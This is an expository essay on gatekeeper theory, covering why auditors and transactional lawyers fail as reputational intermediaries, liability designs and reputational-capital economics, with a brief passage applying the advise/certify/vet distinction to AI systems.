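# Gatekeeper theory: why auditors and lawyers fail as reputational intermediaries, and what carries over to AI advisers

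## Who auditors and transactional lawyers work for, and who relies on them

Gatekeeper theory is a body of legal and economic scholarship about outsiders who could prevent a wrong by refusing to give the help a wrongdoer needs. It usually concerns the professionals around a company that sells shares or bonds to the public: the auditor who examines the accounts, the lawyers who prepare the documents, the investment bank that sells the securities and the agency that rates the debt. Much of the theory comes from two American law professors. Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such outsiders liable for misconduct they did not commit but might have stopped. John Coffee (2006), in a book also titled *Gatekeepers*, asked why auditors, lawyers, securities analysts and credit-rating agencies had failed to stop a run of corporate frauds. Both had to deal with the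 fact that the company under scrutiny chooses and pays the professional, while most of the people who lose money if the professional is lax have no say in the choice or the fee.

Much of the later writing responds to the fraud at Enron, a Texas energy-trading company that used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts and was out of the audit business within a year of the bankruptcy. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* treated the case as the model of what he called gatekeeper failure.

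### The audit opinion

Managers of a company with publicly traded shares prepare the financial statements it publishes, which show what the company owns and owes, what it earned and spent, and where its cash went. US federal law requires an independent public accountant to audit these statements (Laby 2006, *Differentiating Gatekeepers*).

An auditor checks a company's financial statements rather than redoing its books. Under *AS 3101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US public companies, the auditor assesses where misstatements are most likely, examines evidence "on a test basis" (a selection of items, not every transaction), and evaluates the accounting principles and estimates that management chose. The auditor then gives an opinion that the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and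 results. A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it changed the overall picture of the company. The auditor offers reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty, that no material misstatement remains, whether from error or fraud. The report must also state that management is responsible for the statements.

A satisfied auditor gives an "unqualified" opinion. One who is not satisfied can give a qualified opinion (the statements are fair except for some named matter), give an adverse opinion (they are not fair), or disclaim any opinion. In effect, the investor gets a pass or a fail. *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017), published by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, includes the complaint that the report had barely changed since the 1940s and conveyed little of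 what the auditor had learned. The rules in that notice kept the pass/fail opinion but added the year the firm began auditing the company and, for most companies, an account of the matters that required especially difficult judgment. Because a fail is so drastic, auditors probably exert much of their influence in private, by telling management they will not sign until a number changes.

The company's money still pays for all this work, but who hires the auditor has changed. The auditor traditionally reported to the chief financial officer, whose figures it was checking (Fox 2008, *Gatekeeper Failures*, a review of Coffee's book). After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, a stock exchange may not list a company that fails to meet the Act's requirements for an audit committee, a group of directors who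 are independent of management. That committee must itself appoint, pay, retain and oversee the auditor, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*.

Most people who rely on an audit are not the auditor's client. The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board, but lenders and prospective shareholders read it too. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) gives the auditor "a fundamental obligation to protect investors" that transcends its relationship with management and the audit committee. In its 1984 Arthur Young decision, quoted by Laby, the Supreme Court likewise said that an auditor has a "public watchdog" function and owes complete fidelity to the public trust. Directors also depend on the audit. Coffee argued, in Fox's account, that when a company misstates its results, its outside directors are often as fooled as the investors,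 and that no board can do better than its professional advisers allow.

### The transactional lawyer

Transactional lawyers work on deals rather than disputes. In a securities offering, the company's lawyers draft much of the prospectus, the document that describes the company and its securities to buyers. They also investigate the facts behind it ("due diligence") and advise on what the company must disclose. The underwriter, the investment bank that sells the securities to investors, has its own lawyers. In a merger, each side's lawyers negotiate and draft the agreement, review the other company's contracts and pending lawsuits, and make sure the necessary approvals are in place before the deal closes. Each client usually chooses and pays its own lawyers.

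Most of this work has no audience beyond the client, and nobody expects the lawyer to be neutral. In the Arthur Young case, the Supreme Court contrasted the auditor with the private attorney, whom it described as the client's confidential adviser and advocate, with a duty to present the client's case in the most favourable light. Laby draws on that contrast to classify auditors as "independent" gatekeepers, who act as umpires and write for an audience they do not know, and lawyers as "dependent" ones, because the client determines the nature, purpose and scope of their work.

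Outsiders do rely on a few documents from the lawyer. One is the legal opinion, for instance that a company has validly issued its shares or has the power to enter into a merger agreement. Another is negative assurance, a letter stating that nothing has come to the lawyer's attention suggesting that the prospectus is misleading. Fox counts this letter among the ways a professional pledges its reputation. But the letter usually goes to the underwriter, whom investors can sue over a false prospectus and whose main defence is that it took reasonable care. Zi (2020), in *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law*, notes that American underwriters cannot rely only on the other professionals' work and must review those documents themselves, so a letter from counsel is part of their evidence that they took care. Investors benefit indirectly, if at all. Partnoy,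 in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, complained that law firms spend untold hours on due diligence and then make "extraordinarily narrow representations".

Scholars disagree about whether this makes the lawyer a gatekeeper at all. Coffee's *The Attorney as Gatekeeper* (2003) describes three views of the corporate lawyer: an advocate, a "transaction cost engineer" who designs the deal so that the parties waste less on bargaining and checking, and a gatekeeper with some responsibility for the accuracy of what the company discloses. Sceptics object that the third role conflicts with the lawyer's loyalty to the client. They also argue that clients will stop confiding in a lawyer who might have to act against them, and that compliance with the law will fall as a result. Coffee replied that securities lawyers already do a limited amount of gatekeeping, and that a duty to do it would probably give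 them more influence over the client.

### Why an outsider's word is worth paying for

Managers know far more about their company than investors do, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. Investors can't close this gap themselves because they have no access to the company's ledgers, warehouses and contracts. Even with access, a shareholder with a few hundred shares would never recover the cost of an inspection, since every other shareholder would benefit from it too.

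Investors also can't just take the company's word. Zi explains this as a one-off game, in which a company may come to the market only once, the reward for a successful sale is very large, and investors are unlikely to catch a lie beforehand. A company that expects to return for more money has a better reason to be honest, since disappointed investors will charge it more next time. But many companies don't expect to return, or haven't had time to earn investors' trust.

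Partnoy illustrates the gap with a share worth $50 whose buyer does not believe the seller. If we also assume that half the companies on the market have shares worth $50, the other half have shares worth $25, and buyers cannot tell which is which, a buyer who is indifferent to risk will pay the average, $37.50. The better company loses $12.50 on every share, and the worse one gains as much. The better company would therefore pay any amount below $12.50 a share for a statement that buyers believed. Its own assurance would not help, because the worse company would give the same one.

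Investors have more reason to believe an outsider's statement if the outsider has seen the evidence and would lose something by lying. An auditor has access to the books, and it returns to the market every year with other clients, so its future fees depend on people continuing to trust its signature. That trust is its reputational capital. The auditor's inspection also spares thousands of investors from doing their own. Regulators benefit in much the same way, since they too lack the staff to check every company. Zi gives the example of China, where about 700 companies were waiting to list in 2016 and a listing on the main board took 862 days on average, even with professionals doing the first round of checks.

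In the same example, once buyers trust the certificate, a share sells for $50 with one and $25 without. A company is therefore tempted to seek a false certificate, which would add $25 to the price of each share, and the company also chooses the certifier.

### Two meanings of "gatekeeper"

Kraakman defines gatekeepers as private parties with the power to disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He starts from the broader category of third-party liability, which covers accountants and lawyers but also employers who hire illegal immigrants.

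Coffee defines a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors". Partnoy (2004) quotes this definition in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* and calls it narrower than those many other scholars use. Three years earlier, he had complained that legal scholars were unclear about which gate gatekeepers were keeping, and he reported the law professor Ronald Gilson's suggestion that "gatekeeper" and "reputational intermediary" may mean entirely different things. Zi illustrates the difference with a key supplier, which can cripple a company by refusing to deliver. That may satisfy Kraakman's definition, but the supplier doesn't certify anything to investors, as Coffee's definition requires.

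An auditor meets both tests. The law requires the company to have audited statements, so an auditor who refuses to sign can hold up a sale of shares. The auditor signs so that others will believe the statements.

A lawyer who drafts a contract is harder to classify as a gatekeeper. If the deal is fraudulent, the lawyer can decline to draft the contract, which is a refusal to cooperate in Kraakman's sense. How much the refusal disrupts the deal depends on how quickly the client can find another lawyer, and for an ordinary contract that may take an afternoon. Under Coffee's definition, the drafter is not a gatekeeper, because drafting a contract gives investors no assurance. The same lawyer comes much closer to being one when signing a negative assurance letter for the same client's prospectus.

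Coffee includes rating agencies, which grade the risk that a borrower will not repay, in his list of gatekeepers. Whether they meet Kraakman's test depends on the bond. Withholding a rating can stop the sale if the rules that bind the buyers require one, but if a rating is merely useful, the borrower can go ahead without it and pay more interest. Partnoy thought scholars had been too quick to assume that rating agencies prosper by protecting their reputations. He pointed to "regulatory licenses", valuable rights created by regulation, which can distort a gatekeeper's concern for its reputation.

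A bartender vouches for nobody and so is not a gatekeeper under Coffee's definition. But a bartender who refuses another drink to a customer holding car keys may well prevent a crash, which is all that Kraakman's definition requires. The power to refuse does not always bring legal liability. New Hampshire has a statute on liability for serving alcohol, and in *Currier v. Newport Lodge No. 1236* (2022) the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to decide whether a bartender who claimed to have seen no obvious signs of drunkenness could still be liable after a customer drove off and crashed. In *Warr v. JMGM Group, LLC*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland held that a tavern in that state owes no duty to the victim unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the drinker. A gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense is therefore not always subject to gatekeeper liability, for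 which he set further conditions.

Kraakman's meaning of "gatekeeper" is more useful as the general one because it covers people who can stop a wrong without ever addressing an investor. The term "reputational intermediary" then fits Coffee's smaller group.

### Advising, certifying and vetting

Auditors and transactional lawyers both do three kinds of work, and when something goes wrong, it matters which kind failed. They advise when they tell a client what it may or should do and leave the decision to the client. They certify when they make a statement about the client to someone else, who will act on it. They vet when they examine something the client is about to do and either allow or block it. Laby notes that many gatekeepers only advise, without verifying or approving anything. He counts them as gatekeepers because people expect them to steer clients away from illegal conduct.

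The effect of a refusal depends on whether the auditor or lawyer is advising, certifying or vetting. A client can ignore unwelcome advice or ask another firm without any outsider knowing. A client that is refused a certificate has to explain its absence to the people who expected it. A client whose vetter refuses approval cannot go ahead unless it finds a way around the vetter. One lawyer may play all three roles in a single offering. The lawyer may advise the company to disclose a lawsuit and certify in a letter to the underwriter that nothing in the prospectus looks misleading. If the underwriter will not close without that letter, the lawyer can also block the sale.

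An AI system can advise, certify or vet for a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. It is an AI adviser when it answers a finance director who asks whether the company may book a disputed contract as this year's revenue. It certifies when it compares a borrower's invoices with the bank records and produces a statement for the lender. It is an AI vetter when a company lets software agents make payments or change computer code, and routes every proposed action through a second model that approves or blocks it. The principal will usually choose the system and pay its developer, the company that trains the model and sells access to it, much as a client chooses and pays a professional firm. An AI adviser is closer to the lawyer than to the auditor when only the principal reads its answers. An AI vetter does not vouch to investors either, but it is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense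 as long as the principal cannot simply switch it off.

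## Gatekeeper liability: when the law should punish those who could have stopped a wrong

In two articles, Kraakman worked out when a gatekeeper should be legally liable. *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984) compares penalties on a company, on its managers and on the outsiders it depends on. *Gatekeepers* (1986) focuses on the outsiders, whom it calls "de facto cops on the beat". It warns that enlisting them raises the same questions of practicality and cost as any other way of enforcing the law.

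### Why punishing the wrongdoer may not be enough

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a manager can gain $1 million by inflating the accounts and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, any fine above $10 million makes the expected penalty larger than the gain. The state could get the same deterrence with fewer investigators: if the chance of getting caught fell to one in twenty, the fine would have to be above $20 million. Because fines cost little to collect and investigators cost a lot, the cheapest policy in this model is to catch few offenders and impose enormous fines on them.

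Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers, explains why severe penalties fail in practice as a substitute for detection. A manager who owns $3 million can lose at most $3 million, so with a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is only $300,000 and the fraud is still profitable. Prison deters people who have no more money to lose, but it costs the state far more than a fine does. Very severe penalties for small frauds also remove the reason to keep a fraud small. The state therefore still has to pay for more detection.

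The law could instead make the company pay for its employees' wrongs, and *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) reviews the arguments for doing so. A company usually has more money than its employees, and liability gives it a reason to supervise them. But the top managers do the supervising. If they commit the fraud themselves, to keep their jobs as the company nears bankruptcy, a penalty on the company hardly affects them, and the company may be unable to pay it. When the company does compensate shareholders whom its managers misled, the money comes from its other shareholders, who are no more to blame.

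An outside auditor still has its own assets and other clients when the company fails. If it earns a $200,000 profit on the audit and faces the same one-in-ten chance of getting caught, a penalty of a little over $2 million is enough to make it refuse, and a large firm can pay that. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) quotes Kraakman's 1984 observation that such outsiders "are likely to have less to gain and more to lose" than managers. But the argument holds only if outsiders are what Kraakman called "incorruptible" and will not take a share of the proceeds, because a manager with $1 million at stake can offer an auditor much more than $200,000.

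### Refusing, reporting and correcting

A gatekeeper withholds help, whereas a whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. An auditor who finds fake sales and quietly resigns has acted only as a gatekeeper, and the regulator may still know nothing about the sales. A junior bookkeeper who finds the same sales has no approval to withhold but can still report them.

American law treats whistleblowers and gatekeepers differently, as Cunningham explains. Whistleblower rules mostly protect people from retaliation or pay them a share of the money the government recovers. Gatekeeper rules require gatekeepers to monitor the client, and those who fail to do so can be liable for the client's wrong as well as for keeping quiet. Some people must both monitor and report. Since 1995, auditors who discover illegal acts have had to report them to the SEC if the company doesn't respond satisfactorily.

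Auditors have made few such reports. Coffee thought that either there were few real problems or many auditors talked themselves out of seeing them. Cunningham suggests a more favourable explanation: auditors who notice a problem get the company to correct it, so there is nothing left to report. He calls this the "chaperon" thesis, after a distinction Kraakman drew.

Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who keep wrongdoers out, from "chaperones", who monitor a client throughout a continuing relationship and disrupt misconduct as it develops. A gun dealer who refuses to sell to a customer after a failed background check is a bouncer, making one decision about a stranger with very little information. An auditor is mostly a chaperone, since it spends months with the company's records and usually gets management to correct a figure instead of refusing to sign the audit report.

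The distinction affects what the law can require. A legislature can give a bouncer a short checklist, such as an age limit and a document to inspect, and a court can easily tell whether the bouncer followed it. A chaperone needs a looser duty, such as to investigate reasonably, because nobody can list in advance what suspicious accounts will look like. A chaperone learns far more than a bouncer and can correct one bad number without stopping a sound transaction, but it also spends much longer with the people it is supposed to restrain.

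Whether a gatekeeper must refuse or report also changes how it responds to state enforcement. Huang considers a government that catches fewer wrongdoers but punishes each one more heavily. A gatekeeper that must refuse then checks less, because the frauds it let through are less likely to come to light. A gatekeeper that must report may check more or less. It too is less likely to be exposed, but wrongdoers fear its reports more because they lead to heavier punishment.

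### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability was justified only when four conditions all hold. First, practicable penalties cannot deter the misconduct, which is serious. Second, gatekeepers have too little private incentive to refuse their cooperation. Third, they can and will prevent the wrong reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules can induce them to detect the wrong at reasonable cost.

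Accounting fraud by the managers of a failing company meets the condition that penalties on the wrongdoer are not enough to deter it. The losses can be very large, the managers expect to lose their jobs anyway, and neither they nor the company could pay for the damage. Penalties are enough when a solvent company files a required report two weeks late, because the regulator can see on the due date that the report is missing, and a modest daily fine will cost the company more than the delay is worth. Making the auditor liable as well would add a second defendant and more legal fees without much effect on punctuality.

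Without a legal duty, only conscience and the wish to avoid trouble on the premises give a bartender a reason to stop serving a drunk customer. The bar earns money on every drink, while the injuries from a crash fall on people who have never been inside it. A bank that lends its own money and keeps the loan doesn't need the threat of liability to make it check a borrower's accounts, because it will bear the loss if the borrower defaults.

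Scholars disagree about whether auditors need the threat of liability to keep them honest. Victor Goldberg argued in 1988 that an auditor's concern for its reputation was enough, so investors did not need a right to sue. Partnoy replied in 2001 that this was an odd position for anyone who thought companies needed regulating. Companies also have reputations to protect, and if that does not keep them honest, anyone who takes Goldberg's view has to explain why it would keep their auditors honest. Huang, summarising Kraakman, says by contrast that a suitable gatekeeper should already have some incentive to act. The two views are compatible if the incentive is real but too weak, since a gatekeeper with no reason to refuse will need constant policing and one with a strong enough reason needs no liability.

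The wrongdoer's alternatives matter because a gatekeeper's refusal prevents nothing if the wrongdoer can get around it. A US company whose auditor refuses to sign off can look for another, but every auditor it approaches faces the same liability, and it cannot sell shares to the public without an auditor. If a printer refuses to print a misleading brochure, the company can put the same text on its website, so making printers liable would burden them without protecting investors.

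Even when a company cannot avoid gatekeepers, there may be several, each of whom knows only part of the deal. Tuch's earlier article *Multiple Gatekeepers* criticises the theory for assuming either that one gatekeeper acts on a deal or that each could stop a fraud independently. In a share offering, the auditor knows the ledgers, the lawyers know the contracts and the underwriter knows the sales plan. Huang, discussing Tuch's work, notes that if they share liability, each also has a reason to check less and rely on the others.

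An auditor can detect fraud cheaply when the evidence is held by someone with no reason to lie. If a company reports $40 million in a bank account that does not exist, the auditor can find out by writing directly to the bank. The alleged fraud at Aurora Foods, an American food company, was much harder to find. Partnoy describes allegations that managers disabled the accounting software and created a second set of books to fool the auditors. He thought uncovering this would have cost any gatekeeper so much that neither the search nor a later lawsuit over it would have been worthwhile.

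Gatekeeper liability also burdens people and firms other than the gatekeeper. Banks must check their customers for money laundering, and in 2021 HSBC received an $85 million fine for weaknesses in its monitoring. Huang points out that a bank can protect itself by refusing whole groups of customers who look risky, many of whom are innocent and already struggle to get an account. A bank may also tighten its checks mainly to send launderers to a competitor, which then has to tighten its own, and both banks end up spending more than the public gains.

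### What happens to honest clients

Gatekeepers who face a new liability will charge their clients for it. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that when gatekeepers cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones and so charge everyone the same, the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding clients.

In a hypothetical market of 100 companies, 90 are honest and 10 are planning a fraud. A certificate costs the gatekeeper $100,000 to produce. It is worth $250,000 to an honest company and $3 million to a fraudulent one. Competition keeps the fee equal to cost, so without liability all 100 companies buy a certificate, and each honest company gains $150,000.

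Now suppose the gatekeeper expects to pay $2 million for each fraudulent client it certifies. Ten frauds among 100 clients add an average of $200,000 per client to its costs, and the fee rises to $300,000. The honest companies won't pay that, and once they leave, every remaining client is a fraud and the fee rises to $2.1 million. The ten fraudulent companies still pay it, because each expects to make $3 million. If each expected to make only $1 million, they would leave too, but the law would then have prevented ten frauds by shutting 90 honest companies out of the market.

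Hamdani also recognises that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor. Suppose the gatekeeper can run a check that costs $50,000 per company, identifies eight of the ten frauds and never accuses an honest company. It turns those eight away without charging them and spreads its costs over the other 92.

| | Fee | Honest companies certified | Frauds certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100,000 | 90 | 10 |
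| Liability, no way to tell clients apart | $2.1 million | 0 | 10 |
| Liability, with a check that finds eight frauds in ten | about $198,000 | 90 | 2 |

The same liability therefore either ruins the market or cleans it up, depending on how well the gatekeeper can detect fraud, which is a strong reason to take Kraakman's fourth condition seriously. Even when liability cleans up the market, honest companies pay more, and each gains about $52,000 instead of $150,000.

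### Is it better than direct liability?

Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, thinks gatekeeper liability is difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify to a policymaker who is wary of it. The law already punishes individuals and companies, so adding gatekeeper liability is justified only if the whole package deters wrongdoing at lower cost than other packages would, including one with more prosecutors and no gatekeepers. Showing this would require knowing how much fraud continues despite the direct penalties, how much of it gatekeepers would stop, and how many honest transactions the extra cost would prevent.

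In the invented market, one of these numbers can decide whether honest companies stay. If the check finds six frauds in ten, the fee is about $238,000 and they stay. If it finds five, the fee is about $258,000 and they leave. Nobody has measurements that precise for real audits, since the frauds that auditors miss may never be discovered. Tuch's objection is therefore hard to answer with data. But it does not show that direct liability is better, and a sceptic who wanted to abolish gatekeeper liability would need much the same data.

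Tuch makes the point while reviewing a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers report any suspicion about a client to a regulator. A gatekeeper that reported in good faith would be immune from later lawsuits arising out of the information. Tuch imagines an underwriter that reports a suspicion early in a share offering. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the underwriter must still investigate the company thoroughly, and its report proves that it had seen a warning sign. If they read it broadly, the underwriter is safe once it has reported and has much less reason to keep looking. Tuch supported the proposal anyway, because a duty triggered by suspicion would make it harder for gatekeepers to avoid learning inconvenient facts. He suggested also having gatekeepers on the same deal share information with each other, since each might hold a fact that means little alone.

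### Four ways to design the incentive

The usual American rule depends on fault. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares with a materially false registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, is liable almost regardless of how careful it was. Its auditor and underwriters are liable too, unless they can establish a due diligence defence by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. A careful gatekeeper should therefore owe nothing, which limits the price increase that worried Hamdani. But a court has to decide, years later, whether the investigation was reasonable. Partnoy complained that the defence leads gatekeepers to spend money on work meant mainly to look good in court.

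Under strict liability the gatekeeper pays even if it was careful. Nobody has to argue about how careful it was, and the gatekeeper can decide which checks are worth their cost. But one enormous fraud could bankrupt it. Coffee and Partnoy both favoured modified forms of strict liability that limit how much the gatekeeper pays, at least for auditors. Coffee preferred to keep a fault-based rule for lawyers.

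Coffee would make the gatekeeper an insurer of its client's statements, with liability capped at a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from that client. Partnoy gives ten times revenue as an example. An auditor whose best recent year with the client brought in $5 million would pay up to $50 million. Because the cap depends on revenue, it rises when the client buys other services, so an auditor that risks losing more business by refusing to approve the statements also risks greater liability if it approves false ones.

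Partnoy would let the gatekeeper and the company agree on a percentage in advance and publish it. If the company later paid damages for securities fraud, in a settlement or after a judgment, the gatekeeper would owe that percentage of them. The law would set a minimum, which Partnoy suggested could be the gatekeeper's fee or between one and five per cent of the damages. At ten per cent, an auditor would owe $20 million if the company paid $200 million and $100 million if it paid $1 billion. Under Coffee's proposal, the auditor would owe at most $50 million in both cases. Partnoy's proposal therefore gives the auditor a stronger reason to stop a large fraud from growing, but makes the auditor less likely to survive one than Coffee's does. The public also has an interest in the auditor's survival, because four accounting firms dominate the audits of large companies.

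Coffee objected that private bargaining would produce too little liability. The four large firms would all settle near the legal minimum, investors would ignore the percentage during a boom, and managers planning something risky would prefer an auditor with little at stake. Partnoy answered that a published percentage would give smaller firms a new way to compete, that investors would find a single number easier to use than pages of footnotes, and that a rule that works only in calm markets is still worth having. He took the objection about managers more seriously and gave it as the main reason for a legal minimum. If Coffee is right about the firms, nearly everyone would end up at that minimum, and setting it well would matter much more than the freedom to bargain above it.

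Cunningham objected that all such schemes rely on punishment. Threats discourage gatekeepers from offering useful services, because a gatekeeper who shows that he can do a task risks a lawsuit the next time he fails at it. Cunningham thought this explained why auditors had long resisted committing themselves to detect fraud, and lawyers to investigate the facts behind a share offering. He proposed paying gatekeepers who perform well, so that taking on a difficult task could bring a gain as well as a risk.

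Rewarding gatekeepers for preventing fraud is difficult because a prevented fraud may leave nothing to measure. Hamdani and Kraakman suggested instead that when something goes wrong, such as a false report, outside directors (board members who do not work for the company) could claim a reward by proving they had not been negligent. In an ordinary negligence suit, careful directors receive no reward and only avoid having to pay damages. Hamdani and Kraakman argued that their proposal could provide the same incentives as negligence liability at significantly lower cost, and that the analysis extended to other gatekeepers. Someone would still have to judge how careful the directors were, an expense that strict liability avoids.

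### How often auditors pay

All these designs depend on a gatekeeper who fails probably having to pay. During the 1990s that became less likely for American auditors. In 1991 the Supreme Court's Lampf decision required investors suing under the main federal anti-fraud provision to do so within one year of discovering the fraud and within three years of the fraud itself. In 1994 its Central Bank decision ended private suits under that provision against people who had merely aided someone else's fraud, which had been a common way to sue accountants and lawyers. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 required investors to set out specific facts pointing strongly to an intent to deceive before they could see the defendant's documents. It also limited what most defendants who had not acted knowingly had to pay to their own share of the loss. Some investors then turned to state courts,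 but in 1998 Congress blocked most class actions there, in which one suit covers a large group of investors.

Coffee argued in *Understanding Enron* that these changes had made it less legally risky for auditors to go along with their clients, just as consulting work was making it more profitable. There were 192 audit-related suits in 1990, 172 in 1991 and 141 in 1992. In 1996, the first full year under the Reform Act, investors named accountants in only 6 of 105 securities class actions. The earlier figures cover all audit-related suits and the 1996 figure covers only securities class actions, so they do not measure the size of the fall. The number of suits was also already declining before the Central Bank decision and the Reform Act. Still, 6 in 105 is low, given that every public company has an auditor.

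Much later evidence comes from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies sell shares to the public for the first time. IPOs should be a favourable setting for gatekeeper liability, because under Section 11 investors do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability* (Strauss, 2025), a preliminary draft, examined 3,805 offerings and the Securities Act suits that followed between 2000 and 2019. Investors brought 261 suits, about 7 for every 100 offerings. They named the underwriters in roughly 80 per cent of the suits and the auditor in only 16. Strauss could identify only nine accounting firms and seven investment banks that had contributed to a settlement.

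Low numbers could mean that the threat works. If auditors check carefully because they fear Section 11, there will be few frauds and few reasons to sue. Some of Strauss's figures fit this explanation. Only 2.2 per cent of the companies filed for bankruptcy within three years of the offering, and only 16 corrected their accounts for reasons connected with fraud. Rare payments can also frighten a profession. Cunningham cites the law professor Bernard Black's view that a few suits a decade with very high damages are enough.

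The threat of a lawsuit looks weaker in the cases where something had gone wrong. Of the 16 companies that corrected their accounts for fraud-related reasons, only one faced a Securities Act suit that also named its auditor. Strauss also found more than 300 offerings whose auditors were engaged at the time in misconduct that the PCAOB later penalised, but only three of these offerings led to a suit against the accounting firm. Misconduct on one audit does not prove that another client's accounts were false, so investors in most of the 300 may have had nothing to sue over. The 16 corrections are better evidence, but there are very few. Annual audits after the offering, which produced the Enron scandal, mostly fall under other rules and outside the study.

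Strauss attributes the shortage of claims to the cost of a suit. An auditor can rarely use its due diligence defence without months of expensive evidence-gathering. Many defendants would pay a small sum to end the case, but accounting firms have long refused. The investors' lawyers, who work for a share of the winnings and must fund the case themselves, appear to have largely stopped suing auditors. Underwriters, by contrast, are usually promised by the company that it will cover their losses. Several courts have refused to enforce such promises in securities cases, but the parties rarely contest them, so the company normally pays for a settlement that protects the underwriter.

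Strauss also surveyed and interviewed lawyers who work on share offerings. Their answers, which she treats as tentative, suggest that fear of paying damages is not what makes gatekeepers investigate. The lawyers did think the due diligence defence was important, and gatekeepers may investigate because their lawyers tell them to. They may also worry that putting their names to an inaccurate document would damage their relationships with clients.

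## Reputational capital: why a good name was expected to keep auditors honest

Even if auditors rarely pay damages, the fear of losing business might keep them honest. A firm that investors trust can expect fees from many clients for many years, so it would be foolish to risk them all to please one client. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* quotes Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as global chairman of the accounting firm Ernst & Young. He argued that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee because "the reputation of their firm is too important". Economists had already worked out the conditions under which concern for reputation would have this effect.

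### Profits worth protecting

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce its promises and buyers can judge the product only after paying for it. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that every customer hears about any cheating and remembers it, and that a disgraced seller cannot start again under a new name.

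Even these conditions are not enough if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because an honest seller then makes no profit and loses nothing when its customers leave. The price must be far enough above cost that the future profits at risk are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. In Klein and Leffler's formula, with an interest rate of r, a seller stays honest as long as one period of cheating earns it less than (1 + r)/r times its profit in an honest period. At 5 per cent a year that multiple is 21, so a seller making $1 million a year honestly would turn down any one-off gain below $21 million. Klein and Leffler traced the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metals.

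In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), the economist Linda DeAngelo made a related argument that large accounting firms had more to lose than small ones. She was answering critics who complained that underwriters favoured large firms for no good reason, since every firm followed the same auditing standards.

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. An auditor has to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Firms competing for the client know this and bid the first fee below cost, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss from later fees, which exceed the cost of serving the client in those years. That excess is the quasi-rent, and the auditor collects it only if the client stays.

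Suppose an audit costs $1.4 million in the first year and $1 million in each of the next four. Competition drives the fee down to $1.08 million a year, at which the auditor breaks even over five years, ignoring interest. The auditor loses $320,000 in the first year and earns $80,000 above cost in each of the others.

These quasi-rents weaken an auditor with only one client, because after the first year the client can threaten to leave, and the auditor would lose the remaining $320,000. But an auditor with other clients risks losing them too if it gives way. If each client is worth the same amount, a firm with ten clients keeps $320,000 by cheating for one of them and risks losing $2.88 million if the others find out. A firm with 1,000 clients keeps the same $320,000 and risks almost $320 million. DeAngelo treated these quasi-rents as a "collateral bond" that the firm forfeits if it gets caught,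 and concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

She defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The bond gives a firm an obvious reason to report what it finds. Simunic and Stein thought the link between the bond and discovery was vague, and noted that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. A firm with more to lose has a reason to look harder, but that doesn't make its staff better at finding fraud.

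McLennan and Park (2003), in *The Market for Liars*, found that if large audit firms are more honest than small ones, they must also charge more. If both charged the same, the soundest clients of small firms would switch so that investors didn't group them with the weaker companies that use the same auditors. The next soundest would follow, until the small firms had no clients left. Since small firms survive, trusted firms must charge more, and something must stop newcomers from competing the extra profit away. In McLennan and Park's model, newcomers can't compete because some auditors start with a good name and the others cannot earn one, however often they refuse a bribe. Consistent with this, the large accounting firms all descend from firms that expanded across the United States early in the twentieth century.

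Most of the studies McLennan and Park review find that large audit firms charge a premium, although some find none. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) found that Britain's four largest firms earn higher profit margins than smaller ones. A premium for reputation could explain those margins, but so could ordinary market power.

It is less clear that large firms do better audits. In the studies McLennan and Park review, Palmrose (1988) found that the eight largest American firms faced lawsuits less often than the next seven between 1960 and 1985. Stice (1991) found no significant difference after allowing for other characteristics of the auditor and client, and in Britain Lennox (1999) found that large auditors attracted more lawsuits and criticism. Lawsuits are a poor measure of audit quality, because investors have more reason to sue a firm that can pay. A better record also wouldn't prove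 that reputation was responsible. Dye (1993) argued that wealthy firms take more care because they have more to lose in court, which would make large firms better auditors even if clients ignored reputation.

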